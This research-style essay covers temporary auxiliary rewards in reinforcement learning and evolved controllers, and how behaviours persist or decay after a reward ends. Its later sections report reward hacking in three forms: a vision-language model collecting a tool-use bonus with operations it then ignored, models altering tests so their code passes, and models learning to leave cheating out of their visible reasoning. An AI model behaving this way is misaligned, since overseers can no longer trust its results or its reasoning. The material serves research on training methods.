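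Later work on drone racing found that competitive training sometimes needs no dense reward. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained on a sparse reward for competitive success won an average of 91% of their simulated races against drones trained with other rewards. The sparse reward was enough to get learning started, so there was no extra reward to remove. Adding a competitive reward to a dense one did no better than the dense reward by itself and often led to more defeats. But when drones trained alone, a sparse reward did not often beat a dense one.

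### What newer comparisons found

How much it helps to remove the extra reward can depend on how capable the learner already is. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models of three sizes to plan trips with search tools. A plan succeeded only if it met every requirement, such as the budget and the traveller's preferences. One training reward gave partial credit for each requirement, another rewarded only complete success, and a staged reward began with partial credit and ended by rewarding only complete success. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which each model produced a successful plan.

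| Reward during training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit throughout | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Partial credit, then success only | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The staged reward was best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest. Wu and colleagues think the largest model could use the detailed feedback directly, so changing the reward only restricted it. With 1,000 requests, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest model's gain could be due to chance, but the largest model's loss of nearly 6 points is less likely to be. None of the models faced a true bootstrap problem, because training on worked examples had already brought their success rates to between 7% and 20%.

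Two robotics papers report the same pattern as Bansal and colleagues, in which a dense reward helps early in training and hinders later. *AtomicRL* (2026), on long manipulation tasks, attributes the later harm to dilution, since a lasting extra reward makes final success a smaller part of the total and draws the learner towards local gains. Its remedy is to reduce the weight of a potential-based bonus linearly. In theory such a bonus could stay, so the reduction is meant to help learning in practice. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) compares schedules on a simulated pushing task, with a dense reward that the system has to learn. Keeping the weight high late in training gave worse results than lowering it. Starting at full weight slowed learning, apparently because the learned reward was still unreliable, so the weight of such a reward needs to rise before it falls.

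Designers often change the reward and the difficulty of the task together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. *CORAL* (2026) separates them for a simulated car that learns to drive to a destination. One schedule changed the weights of the reward terms in stages, and another lengthened the routes. The study tested both schedules together, each one alone, and neither. Using both schedules gave the best results on the study's two measures.

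Some researchers recommend the reverse order. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) switched from a sparse reward to a potential-based dense one, and report better and faster learning on robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks. They compare the sparse stage to a toddler's free exploration. Their earlier study, *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024), made the switch at one of three points in the first quarter of training. This order can only work if the agent learns something useful before the switch. A humanoid that falls over within a few steps probably would not, so the result does not contradict the one from the wrestling games.

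*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) taught language models to look things up by rewarding searches at first, then removing that reward abruptly. For the first 350 questions, a model earned 0.5 points for searching at least once and 0.5 for the correct format, whether or not its answer was right. For the next 8,148 questions, it earned points for matching the correct answer and none for searching. In a comparison in *R1-Searcher++* (2025), the finished model still made between two and three searches per question. The questions required facts from several documents, so the answer reward probably kept searching worthwhile. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) also trains search first and then rewards only the answer, aiming to replace exhaustive searching with more accurate searching.

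### Waiting for progress before switching

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, compared several ways of timing a change of reward, though their schedule adds reward terms instead of removing them. A simulated robot first learns the task alone, then also has to move smoothly or save energy. They tried switching after 250,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps, when the task reward reached half of its maximum, and when it stopped improving. They also tried timing the switch by how well the controller had fitted its own value estimates.

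To detect a plateau, they fitted a line to the recent task rewards and switched when its slope stayed close to zero. The line is also flat before the learner starts to improve, so they added the condition that the reward be at least 1.5 times that of a random policy.

All the rules gave similar results except the switch after 250,000 steps, which came too early but still did better than using the full reward from the start. In a fish-swimming task, the reward never reached the fixed threshold, so the switch never happened. Freitag and colleagues preferred the plateau rule because it doesn't require choosing a threshold for each task. On a set of robot-arm tasks, their staged method succeeded 97.6% of the time, against 62.1% without stages. Freitag and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of automated trucks by Pathare and colleagues, who added reward terms in three stages and found the method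 largely ineffective.

A designer who removes the extra reward when a score levels off should choose that score carefully. In the light-and-target task, approach levels off once nearly all the robots have the tendency to approach, often long before the first learner appears. A plateau rule based on approach would therefore often remove the reward too early. A rule based on the unbiased task score would keep the reward until learning appeared, provided that the score first had to rise well above 0.5.

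### Value estimates that still include the old reward

Suddenly removing a bonus causes an extra problem for many reinforcement learners. Their estimates of future reward, V(s), still include the bonus, so the estimates are too high until new experience corrects them.

Suppose a robot stays beside a light and earns a bonus of 0.1 per step, with a discount of 0.9. Its estimate settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. After a sudden stop the correct value is zero, but with a step size of 0.1 each update changes the estimate to

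V + 0.1(0 + 0.9V − V) = 0.99V.

The estimate takes 69 updates to halve. With a discount of 0.99 it starts at 10 and takes 693.

Meanwhile, every step brings less reward than the robot estimated. Many methods make an action more likely when the result beats the estimate and less likely when it falls short. After a sudden stop, such a method may make whatever the robot is doing less likely, including actions that help with the task. Removing the bonus gradually keeps the error smaller. If the bonus falls to zero over 1,000 updates, the estimate in the first example is never more than about 0.1 too high, compared with 1 after a sudden stop.

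For learners that train on stored steps, the stored rewards go out of date too. Freitag and colleagues solve this by storing the parts of the reward separately and adding them up with the current weights each time the learner uses a step. In a small test with two runs per setting, deleting the stored steps at the switch made training less stable. Restarting the networks also disrupted training, which soon recovered.

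They expected a sudden switch to upset the value estimates, and compared it with linear and smoothly curved changes over 50,000 to 200,000 steps. The results were largely similar, though longer changes did slightly better. This is probably because the task reward was present before and after the switch, so much of the value estimates remained correct. If a designer replaces one reward entirely, as Song and colleagues did with the search reward, estimates from the first stage are much less accurate in the second.

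Sudden changes can do much more damage in other settings. *SafeExplorer* (2026) varied the safety radius within which a recovery system intervenes while a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Compared with changing the radius linearly, changing it in four jumps gave about half the reward and 5.5 times as many falls, over ten runs of each. This is only indirect evidence against sudden withdrawal, because the experiment changed a safety radius rather than a reward.

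Methods that compare several attempts at the same problem, like the one Wu and colleagues used, keep no value estimates that could go out of date. Evolution keeps none either, but a program that copies its best controllers into the next generation must score them again whenever w changes. Otherwise their old scores will include a bonus that new controllers can no longer get.

### A bonus for a tool the model avoids

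Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, used a self-limiting bonus to train a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and videos. The model could zoom in on part of an image or select frames from a video, but before any training its answers were right 23% of the time when it used these operations and 50% of the time when it reasoned only in words. Many questions also did not need the operations. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore taught the model to stop using them before it had learned to use them well.

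The team first trained the model on 7,500 worked examples, some of which included mistakes and corrections. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight answers per question and this reward for each answer:

r + α × max(H − q, 0) × u + β × min(N − n, 0)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, u is 1 if the answer used a visual operation and 0 otherwise, q is the share of answers to the same question that used one, and n is the number of operations in the answer. The constants were α = 0.5, H = 0.3, β = 0.05 and N = 1. If one answer in eight used an operation, its bonus was 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875. If two did, each received 0.025, and if three or more did, there was no bonus because q was above 0.3. The last term deducts 0.05 for every operation after the first.

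A bonus of less than a tenth of a point can still have a large effect. The usual form of this training method, called GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight answers are correct and one of them earns the bonus, its adjusted score is about 2.65, the same as for a single correct answer among eight with no bonuses. When answers tie on correctness, the size of the bonus therefore doesn't matter, and slowly reducing α would have no effect until it reached zero. A linear decline has the same problem under selection by rank.

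Without the bonus, the share of answers that used visual operations fell from about 55% to zero in 240 training steps. With it, the share fell for about 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80%. The formula explains much of this pattern. The share started well above 30%, so the bonus was zero for many questions and did little to stop the early fall. By the time the share rose again, the bonus had mostly vanished, so correct answers must have driven the increase.

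| Test | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| V*, small details in large images | 84.3 | 81.1 |
| TallyQA, counting objects | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| MVBench, videos | 67.8 | 66.4 |
| InfographicVQA, infographics | 84.0 | 80.7 |

The average gain was 2.5 points. But one version of the model, trained without the examples of corrected mistakes, exploited the bonus. It carried out visual operations that often failed, ignored the results and worked out the answer in words, so it could collect both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer. A self-limiting bonus limits how much a model can gain from such an exploit, but does not prevent the exploit.

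*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) tested the same bonus on questions about where objects are in space, which require zooming in less often. Without any bonus, a model that had already learned to zoom went from using it in around 20% of answers to 2%, but its accuracy still rose to 59.2%. Bonuses kept use high but raised accuracy only slightly. A model that could never zoom during training reached 58.1%, so early zooming may have helped the first model learn to answer without it, though the 1.1-point gap is small.

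Kim and colleagues found that training narrowed the range of answers with or without a bonus for using the zoom tool. This resembles the loss of variety in an evolving population, and a bonus for one behaviour does not prevent it. They got the best accuracy by encouraging varied answers, although zooming still declined.

A permanent bonus also fails to teach a model when to use a tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), an extra 0.1 points for correct answers that used a zoom tool made the model zoom more often, both on questions it got wrong without the tool and on questions it could already answer. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) instead rewards the model for how much its choice of region helps, separately from the final answer, so an unhelpful zoom should earn little.

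### Letting the run set the weight

The bonus in *Pixel Reasoner* comes from a constraint: get as many answers right as possible while using visual operations in at least a share H of them. A standard way to enforce such a constraint is to adjust the weight during training:

α ← max(0, α + η(H − q))

The constant η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight α rises while the behaviour is too rare and falls when it is common enough, so the designer does not have to guess how large a bonus the learner needs. Su and colleagues mention this option but keep α fixed for simplicity, since their bonus already vanishes once q reaches H. But if the behaviour has been rare for a long time, α may have grown large and will take a while to fall after the behaviour becomes common.

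Both versions enforce a share the designer chose, even if less of the behaviour would serve the task better. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed an alternative, which Freitag and colleagues describe as learning on two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns from the task reward plus weighted shaping rewards. At the upper level, the program adjusts the weights to increase the task reward alone. If an extra reward starts to lower the agent's task reward, its weight should fall without any schedule.

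However, the upper level can compare choices of weights only if they lead to different task rewards. If every attempt scores zero, the designer still has to choose the first extra reward by hand.

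## What happens to the behaviour after the reward is removed

Once the weight of the extra reward reaches zero, whether the rewarded behaviour persists depends on whether it raises, lowers or does not affect the task score. Mutation keeps damaging the behaviour in all three cases, and a working behaviour is usually easier to break than to build, so it tends to disappear unless selection removes the individuals in which it is broken.

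### Useful, neutral and costly behaviours

This example assumes a large population that reproduces without crossover and in proportion to fitness. Each controller has either an intact or a broken version of the behaviour. In each generation, mutation breaks the behaviour in a share *u* of the offspring of intact parents and never repairs it. The example also assumes that every controller is intact when the designer removes the reward, and that *u* = 0.01.

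If the behaviour now earns task reward, a controller without it leaves fewer offspring, by a fraction *s*. Let *p* be the intact share. The average controller then leaves 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) times as many offspring as an intact one, so the intact share in the next generation is

*p*(1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *p*)).

This equals *p* when *s*(1 − *p*) = *u*, so the population settles at

*p* = 1 − *u*/*s*.

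With *s* = 0.1, 90% of controllers keep the behaviour indefinitely. The same formula gives the 94 approachers in 100 from the light-and-target task, where 2% of offspring lost the tendency and robots that lost it scored a third lower.

If the behaviour makes no difference to the task score, selection does not remove the broken copies. The intact share after *t* generations is (1 − *u*)ᵗ, where *u* is the chance per generation that a mutation breaks the behaviour. At *u* = 0.01, the share halves in about 69 generations.

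If the behaviour lowers the score, selection and mutation both make it less common. Suppose an intact controller leaves 10% fewer offspring than a broken one. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of intact controllers to the broken ones already present by 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The intact share halves in about 22 generations.

| Generations after removal | Useful (*s* = 0.1) | Neutral | Costly (10% fewer offspring) |
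|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| 22 | 91% | 80% | 51% |
| 69 | 90% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 90% | 13% | almost none |

After ten generations the three populations still look much alike.

A useful behaviour can disappear too. If *s* is no larger than *u*, mutation breaks the behaviour faster than selection can remove the broken copies. Suppose a behaviour depends on 50 connection weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per generation of a mutation that ruins the behaviour. Then *u* is about 0.05, and a 4% advantage in offspring is too small to preserve it. This can easily happen after the reward is removed, because a behaviour that earned a large bonus may bring only a small benefit on the task.

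Nelson and Sanford (2011) report such a threshold in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*. When the logic functions changed fitness by about 0.075 or less, no new ones evolved and the existing ones disappeared. Their wider conclusions about evolution are contested, but the formula also predicts a threshold.

The assumption that a broken behaviour is never repaired is less accurate for some behaviours than for others. If a share *v* of the offspring of broken parents regain a neutral behaviour, the intact share of the population settles at *v*/(*u* + *v*) instead of zero. A behaviour that needs many matching settings may have *v* = 0.0001, which leaves about 1% of the population intact. But whether a robot turns towards a light or away from it may depend on the sign of a single connection. If mutation flips that sign equally often in both directions, the intact share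 falls only to 50%, the level expected by chance.

### Small populations and protected controllers

Robot experiments often use populations of 100 or fewer, where chance matters more. With *s* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.01, chance would take millions of generations to eliminate a useful behaviour from a population of 100 controllers, but somewhat under a thousand on average with 20 controllers.

Population size doesn't change the average rate at which a neutral behaviour is lost, but individuals in a small population tend to keep or lose it together. After 69 generations, half the individuals in a large population still have the behaviour. Among very small populations, roughly half have mostly kept it and the rest have mostly lost it, so two runs with the same settings can have opposite results.

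Large populations without crossover can also lose a behaviour suddenly. When a mutation greatly improves the task score, the descendants of that one mutant take over. If the mutant lacked the old behaviour, the whole population soon lacks it too, even though the improvement was unrelated to that behaviour. Crossover reduces this risk by letting the improvement combine with an intact copy of the behaviour. In a related effect, simulations in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* showed that adaptation to a common environment interfered with adaptation to a rarer one, although doing well in one did not require doing badly in the other. Low recombination rates made the interference much worse. A behaviour that helps in only one trial out of twenty may therefore be at risk even though it still earns some task reward.

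Many programs copy their best controllers unchanged into the next generation. If scores have no noise and the best controllers need the behaviour to be the best, at least one intact copy always survives. This protects a useful behaviour even when its *s* is smaller than *u*.

Elitism protects a neutral behaviour much less than a useful one. A controller that has lost the behaviour can tie with the best one, and which of them is copied then depends on the program's tie-breaking rule. As soon as a slightly better controller appears without the behaviour, it replaces the one being preserved. But if the task score has stopped improving, the same few controllers may stay at the top for hundreds of generations and keep producing offspring that show a useless behaviour. A designer could easily mistake this for evidence that the behaviour helps.

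The method of choosing parents also affects *s*. If only the top half of the population breeds, a consistent difference of a tenth of a point can decide which controllers are in that half, so a tiny benefit on the task can preserve a behaviour. Noise in the scores weakens this effect.

### Digital organisms with functions they no longer need

Lenski and colleagues kept every reward in place until the end of their experiments on the logic function EQU. Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, removed all the rewards except the one for EQU. She, Ofria and Lenski published this experiment in 2007.

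She first evolved ten populations with all nine logic functions rewarded and took the most common organism from each. These ten ancestors could each perform six to nine functions, including EQU. From each ancestor she started ten new populations of 3,600 organisms and rewarded only EQU. An organism now received the reward every time it performed EQU, instead of once per lifetime.

Under the new reward, fitness rose on average for every ancestor, and organisms in 95 of the 100 populations came to perform EQU more often, in many cases tens or hundreds of times per lifetime. But only 7 populations lost every unrewarded function.

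Ostrowski took the ancestor whose descendants had lost the least and ran ten more populations from it with no function rewarded. All ten lost every function, so too little time or mutation can't explain why so many functions survived in the earlier populations.

She found a better explanation by disabling each instruction in an ancestor's program in turn and recording which functions stopped working. In one ancestor, every instruction needed for OR, which outputs 1 wherever at least one of two strings has a 1, was also needed for EQU, so no mutation to those instructions could remove OR without also removing EQU. All ten populations from this ancestor kept OR. Across all the ancestors, functions with no instructions of their own were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival dropped quickly as the number of separate instructions rose. The surviving functions were still neutral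 in that they earned nothing, but selection for EQU preserved the code that produced them.

Ostrowski also asked whether the lost functions had decayed through disuse or been removed by selection. She traced the ancestry of the final organisms and measured how each mutation affected fitness when only EQU was rewarded. If a mutation destroyed a function and also raised fitness, selection had favoured the loss. Such a mutation could raise fitness by saving the time spent on an unrewarded calculation, or by also improving EQU.

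| Mutations in the ancestry of the final organisms | Number | Share that raised fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed an unrewarded function | 470 | 36% |
| Did not | 13,718 | 24% |

Mutations that destroyed a function were more likely than others to be beneficial, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of the ten ancestors. Ostrowski concluded that selection was an important cause of the losses. But nearly two thirds of the mutations that destroyed a function were not beneficial. They must have spread by chance or alongside a beneficial mutation, so disuse accounted for more of the losses than selection did.

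Disuse was relatively more important at the higher mutation rate, though the difference was modest. Ostrowski repeated the experiment at one-tenth and three times the original mutation rate, adjusting the length of the runs to keep the total supply of mutations about the same. At the low rate, each population had on average 1.9 function-destroying mutations that were beneficial and 2.8 that brought no benefit. At the high rate, the averages were 1.4 and 3.2.

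Bacteria don't always lose abilities they have stopped using. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) discusses *E. coli* populations that have lived on glucose alone for 50,000 generations. Early in that experiment, most changes in the conditions the bacteria could grow in were side effects of selection, which broadened their abilities in some respects and narrowed them in others. Ostrowski notes that after 20,000 generations, populations with raised mutation rates had not lost significantly more of their ability to use other foods than the others had, as they should have if disuse had been the main cause.

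### A behaviour that another behaviour depends on

If two behaviours share parts, rewarding one may preserve the other, but rewarding the second won't necessarily preserve the first. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski tested this with two of the earlier ancestors in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (2015). They rewarded one function and either ignored or penalised another. Each row of the table gives the number of populations, out of 100, that lost the unrewarded function.

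| Ancestor | Rewarded | Other function | Lost when ignored | Lost when penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| A | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| B | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| B | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| B | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| B | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

Rewarding EQU almost always preserved OR and AND, because these ancestors used the code for the simpler functions to calculate EQU. Rewarding one of the simpler functions never preserved EQU, because EQU needed many additional instructions that no longer earned a reward.

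This suggests that an auxiliary behaviour is likely to last if the final behaviour uses it as a component. Di Paolo's robots, for example, still had to approach the light to hear the sound that signalled them to move away. The sumo wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues trained presumably still had to stay on their feet to win after the reward for standing had faded out.

One behaviour's dependence on another is not always permanent. When Ostrowski and colleagues penalised OR, all 200 populations evolved a way to calculate EQU without it. When they penalised AND, only 47 of 100 populations did the same. Each performance of EQU counted for +5 in an organism's energy reward, and each performance of AND counted for −2. An organism that performed both once therefore still gained 3, and a mutation that destroyed both would have lowered its fitness. So the other 53 populations kept performing AND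 even though it reduced their energy reward.

Those populations would have done better without AND, because the organisms improved most at EQU after separating it from AND. They almost never separated the two when AND was merely ignored. The penalty made some intermediate mutations less harmful, which allowed populations to reach the better solution. Removing a reward may therefore leave a population with a workable but inferior method, and a temporary penalty might help it find a better one. Ostrowski and colleagues kept their penalty for the whole run, so they did not test a temporary one.

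### When the old response becomes harmful

In an experiment in *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a population replaces a learned response after it has become harmful. A simulated body moves around a dish containing food. A controller with 20 adjustable numbers drives the body for a limited lifetime, which runs out twenty times more slowly near the food. When a controller expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body. No one scores the controllers, but those that stay near food last longer and so leave more copies.

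After the controllers had evolved to steer by a food sensor, Shkolnikov swapped its left and right signals, so the old response now drove the body away from the food. When he stopped mutation at the same time, populations spent less than 1% of their time near food. When mutation continued and its size could evolve, populations in all three runs recovered to spend more than 40.5% of their time near food, the most a constant push could achieve without sensing. The typical weight on the food sensor changed sign, so evolution had reversed the old response.

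In a second test, Shkolnikov switched the food to a different source in the dish. Populations that could still mutate spent 80%, 54% and 72% of their time near the new food source in the three runs, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for frozen populations.

The frozen populations failed because they kept their old responses perfectly. Persistence is informative only if the controllers keep changing after the reward ends. If the designer stops changing them at that point, as with the frozen parts in Téllez and Angulo's design, the behaviour persists trivially.

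The experiment supports the prediction for behaviours that reduce fitness, but not the exact rates. Each condition had only three independent runs, and populations with a fixed mutation size recovered less reliably. One such version stayed near zero in all three runs, and the other reached 44%, 53% and 5%. Staying near food was also rewarded throughout, so the experiment tested a change in the meaning of a sensor signal, not the removal of an auxiliary reward.

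### What the behaviour made possible

A temporary reward can succeed even if the behaviour it established disappears, because that behaviour may have been needed only to reach the later one the designer wants. In the light-and-target task, for example, the habit of trying the light first can drift away while selection preserves the learning ability it made possible. Likewise, in Lenski and colleagues' experiments, most of the mutations that first produced EQU destroyed a simpler function.

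*Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior* (Bongard, 2011) used a temporary body instead of a temporary reward. Bongard evolved neural networks to make simulated four- and six-legged robots walk to a light 20 metres away. At first, each robot started life with a legless, eel-like body and gradually grew legs as it moved. Once a controller reached the light, Bongard made the legs grow sooner, so that the robot was fully upright after two thirds of its life, and later after one third. In the final phase, robots stood upright on full-sized legs from the start.

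Bongard compared evolving controllers on the changing body with evolving them on the upright body throughout and with three other schemes. He placed the light in five positions, each requiring a sharper turn than the last, and ran 100 trials for every combination of robot, scheme and position, 5,000 in all. The changing body led to successful upright walking significantly faster for all five positions with the six-legged robot, but only for the hardest position with the four-legged robot.

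Bongard also tested each controller 100 more times while small random forces disturbed the robot, and those that had evolved with a changing body lost less of their performance. He suggests this is because they had to cope with a wide range of relations between movement and sensation as they evolved.

The early body was gone by then, but part of the early behaviour remained. In the run Bongard describes in detail, the first successful robot began life without legs, so it moved by bending its spine. The final upright robot had always had legs, but it still moved its spine in a similar way, and some of its six legs hardly moved. Evolution had adapted the old gait into a useful part of the new one, since the spine still helped to move the robot.

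This result depended on a gradual transition. In one of the other schemes, the body changed from one phase to the next but stayed the same throughout each robot's life. This made the task harder than using the upright body from the start, because controllers suddenly had to operate a body they had never operated before. When the body changed during life, controllers had to operate the upright form from the first phase, and each later phase only increased the time they had to control it. Bongard also tried two other growth sequences. The one that included every form in the first phase worked well, while the one that introduced the adult form suddenly in the second phase did poorly.

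In *Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024), the early behaviour disappeared completely but its benefit remained. Simulated agents had to move to a target on a flat surface. Each agent saw the target's position in a coordinate system rotated by an unknown angle, so it had to learn during its life how its movements related to what it saw. The agents could learn in two ways. One was a standard reinforcement learning method that used the reward at the end of each attempt. The other changed the network's connections according to its internal signals, without access to the reward.

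Learning from reward appeared within a few generations. Evolution then improved the second kind of learning until it was sufficient on its own. By the end of the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed most closely, reward caused almost no changes to the connections, and the other four runs were similar. The evolved agent did well after about 5 attempts and reached its best performance in 10, compared with more than 3,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

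When Arnold and colleagues left out learning from reward from the start, performance stayed near zero for all 1,500 generations. So reward-driven learning seems to have been needed to reach the better method in the time available, but not to keep it. About half of the mutations to connection weights used what the parent had learned during its life, which helped this transition. Ordinary random mutation might not have transferred the skill as easily.

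### Trained controllers

Reinforcement learning has no mutation that steadily breaks unused behaviours. Suppose a learner shows a behaviour with probability *p*, which it calculates from a stored preference *z* as *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). After an attempt with reward *R*, a common method compares *R* with a baseline *b* and changes *z* as follows:

- if the learner showed the behaviour: *z* rises by α(*R* − *b*)(1 − *p*)
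- if it did not: *z* falls by α(*R* − *b*)*p*

The first change happens with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. If *R*₁ is the average reward with the behaviour and *R*₀ the average without it, the expected change is

α*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

When the behaviour no longer affects the reward, *R*₁ equals *R*₀ and the expected change in *z* is zero. Individual updates still move *z* up or down by chance, so the behaviour may become more or less common.

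The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also means that training removes a firmly established habit slowly, even if the habit lowers the learner's reward. A learner that shows the habit 99.9% of the time tries the alternative only once in a thousand attempts, so it has few chances to discover that the alternative earns more reward. By this formula, the habit takes about 76 times as many attempts to fall from 99.9% to 50% as from 90% to 50%. In an evolving population under selection alone, the fall from 99.9% would take only about three times as long as the fall from 90%, because the few individuals without the habit can multiply.

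Methods that compare a group of answers to the same question also can't show whether a habit makes answers worse if every answer in the group has it. If a language model shows a habit in 99.9% of its answers, a group of eight includes an answer without it less than 1% of the time. This is a reason to withdraw an auxiliary reward before the behaviour becomes nearly universal.

Few behaviours are exactly neutral in practice. A detour of five steps at a discount of 0.99 reduces the value of a final reward by about 5%, so training slowly discourages the detour. A bonus for varied actions pushes *p* towards one half. Designers of language models often add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, which helps preserve whatever that version did, including things the designers don't want.

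A neutral behaviour can also disappear because the learner is learning something else. The same connections are used in many situations, so a change that improves the response to one may alter the response to another. Suppose a controller has three weights, and its output is the sum of the first two in situation A and the last two in situation B. If training lowers the output in B by 1, the standard update takes 0.5 off each of B's two weights. The output in A then falls by 0.5, although the learner never practised A. Later practice would restore the response in A if it still earned reward, but without that reward nothing corrects the change.

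Like mutation, this interference damages behaviours that nothing maintains, but it is less random. It mainly affects behaviours that share connections with what the learner is learning, and it stops once the learner stops changing. A neutral behaviour may therefore last a long time in a controller that has mastered its task, but disappear quickly in one that moves on to a similar task.

A network may also keep an old behaviour because it has become worse at learning. Shkolnikov cites Dohare and colleagues (2024), who found that standard deep networks can gradually lose the ability to learn when trained for a long time on changing tasks. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time preserved this ability.

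In language models trained to use tools, searching continued after its reward was removed, probably because it still helped with the answers. Zooming in on images declined, with no loss of accuracy.

### Habits left by a faulty reward

A language model trained with a faulty reward can learn habits that its designer did not want. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. Once the reward is corrected, altering the tests earns no reward or is penalised, but only further training can remove the habit.

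Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that later training often helps, but not reliably in every situation. A fairly small amount can greatly reduce a bad habit if it covers the kinds of situation in which the habit appears. If it consists mainly of ordinary conversations, the model may behave well in conversation but still cheat on long coding or tool-use tasks. The training does not directly correct behaviour in situations it leaves out, so any improvement there has to carry over from the situations it covers.

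Penalising cheating can also go wrong if the designer detects it from the model's written reasoning. The penalty then discourages writing about the cheating as well as the cheating itself, and a model can learn to leave it out of its reasoning and continue to cheat.

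## Testing whether a behaviour has persisted

If a behaviour remains long after its reward is removed, the reward may have established it. The behaviour might also have evolved without it, or might be decaying too slowly to notice. A single run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so the designer has to compare groups of runs, called arms.

### Three arms with the same effort

One arm never receives the auxiliary reward, one receives it throughout, and one receives it until withdrawal. The experiment then goes like this:

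1. Before the first run, write down how to measure the behaviour, what level counts as having it, and when the reward will end.
2. Start the same number of independent runs in each arm, each from its own random population.
3. Give every run the same total number of trials. If the withdrawal arm evolves for 500 generations with the reward and 350 without it, the other two arms also evolve for 850.
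4. Freeze the final controllers and test them on new trials, scoring every arm on the task reward alone.
5. Measure the behaviour separately, for example as the share of trials in which a robot goes to the light.
6. Change the light, or the robot's light sensor, and see whether the task score changes.

The 350 generations in step 3 are based on the expected rate of decay. If 1% of controllers lose a neutral behaviour each generation, about 3% still have it after 350 generations. A designer can estimate the rate by making 1,000 mutated copies of a working controller and counting how many have lost the behaviour. If only two have, the share of controllers with the behaviour takes about 350 generations to halve, and an equally thorough test would take more than 1,700 generations.

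Trained controllers have no such rate, so the choice is more arbitrary. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a language model to write long, researched answers, with an auxiliary reward for citations. At step 650 the team split training into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and continued both to step 1,300. The branch without the reward averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks and the other averaged 60.6, so the reward was probably no longer improving the answers much.

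Branching saves effort because both branches share the first half of training. But there was only one pair of branches, so the difference of 0.6 may be chance. Testing whether the reward helped during the first 650 steps would require another arm that never received it. Finding out whether the model kept citing requires counting citations in both branches.

Scoring every arm on the task reward alone is normal in reward shaping, as Bahrpeyma notes. If the final test also counted the auxiliary reward for the arm that keeps it, that arm could score higher without doing the task any better.

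The counts of the behaviour in the three arms then suggest an explanation:

| Never rewarded | Rewarded throughout | Reward withdrawn | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | Common | The reward established the behaviour, and something else now maintains it |
| Rare | Common | Rare | The behaviour lasts only as long as the reward |
| Common | Common | Common | The behaviour evolves without the reward |
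| Rare | Rare | Rare | The reward was too weak, or the behaviour too hard to evolve |

Task scores don't always reflect whether a behaviour has persisted. The sumo wrestlers that kept their reward for standing up did stand up, but they lost their matches. A robot can also lose the rewarded behaviour but keep a later skill that developed from it.

A fourth arm, with the reward only late in the run, can show whether early timing matters. If a late reward works as well as an early one, the reward's benefit can't come from getting the search started. *EchoRL* (2026), a paper on training language models, includes a similar test, although its auxiliary term is part of the training loss and not a reward. One condition had the term only in steps 1 to 200, one only in steps 300 to 500, and one throughout, all with the same data, random seeds and training budget.

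### Finding out what the controller uses

A high task score does not show that a controller uses the cue. In Montes-Gonzalez (2026), *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, two simulated e-puck robots had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and the other could sense where it came from. Fitness counted only the time the robots spent on the food, with no reward for signalling.

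Three independent runs reached similar scores in different ways, so the scores alone would not have distinguished them. In one run, the robots used a signal that carried information about the food. In another, they signalled permanently, like a beacon, and in the third they did not use the signal. When the arena grew, the informative signal worked best.

Agents can also find their way without any outside cue. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved digital organisms in environments that required information about past experience, and one population evolved a way to count its steps. A robot that counted its steps could reach a lit target every time without using the light.

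To find out what a controller uses, the designer changes the cue or the sensor in otherwise normal trials:

| Change | If the robot uses the light | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the light | Its score falls | Its score stays the same |
| Move the light away from the target | It goes to the light | It goes to the target, or to the target's usual place |
| Make the light mark the wrong end | It goes to the wrong end, at least at first | Its score stays the same |
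| Disable the light sensor | Its score falls | Its score stays the same |

Reversing the light's meaning also separates robots that learn from robots that only approach, because only the learners switch after a failed visit.

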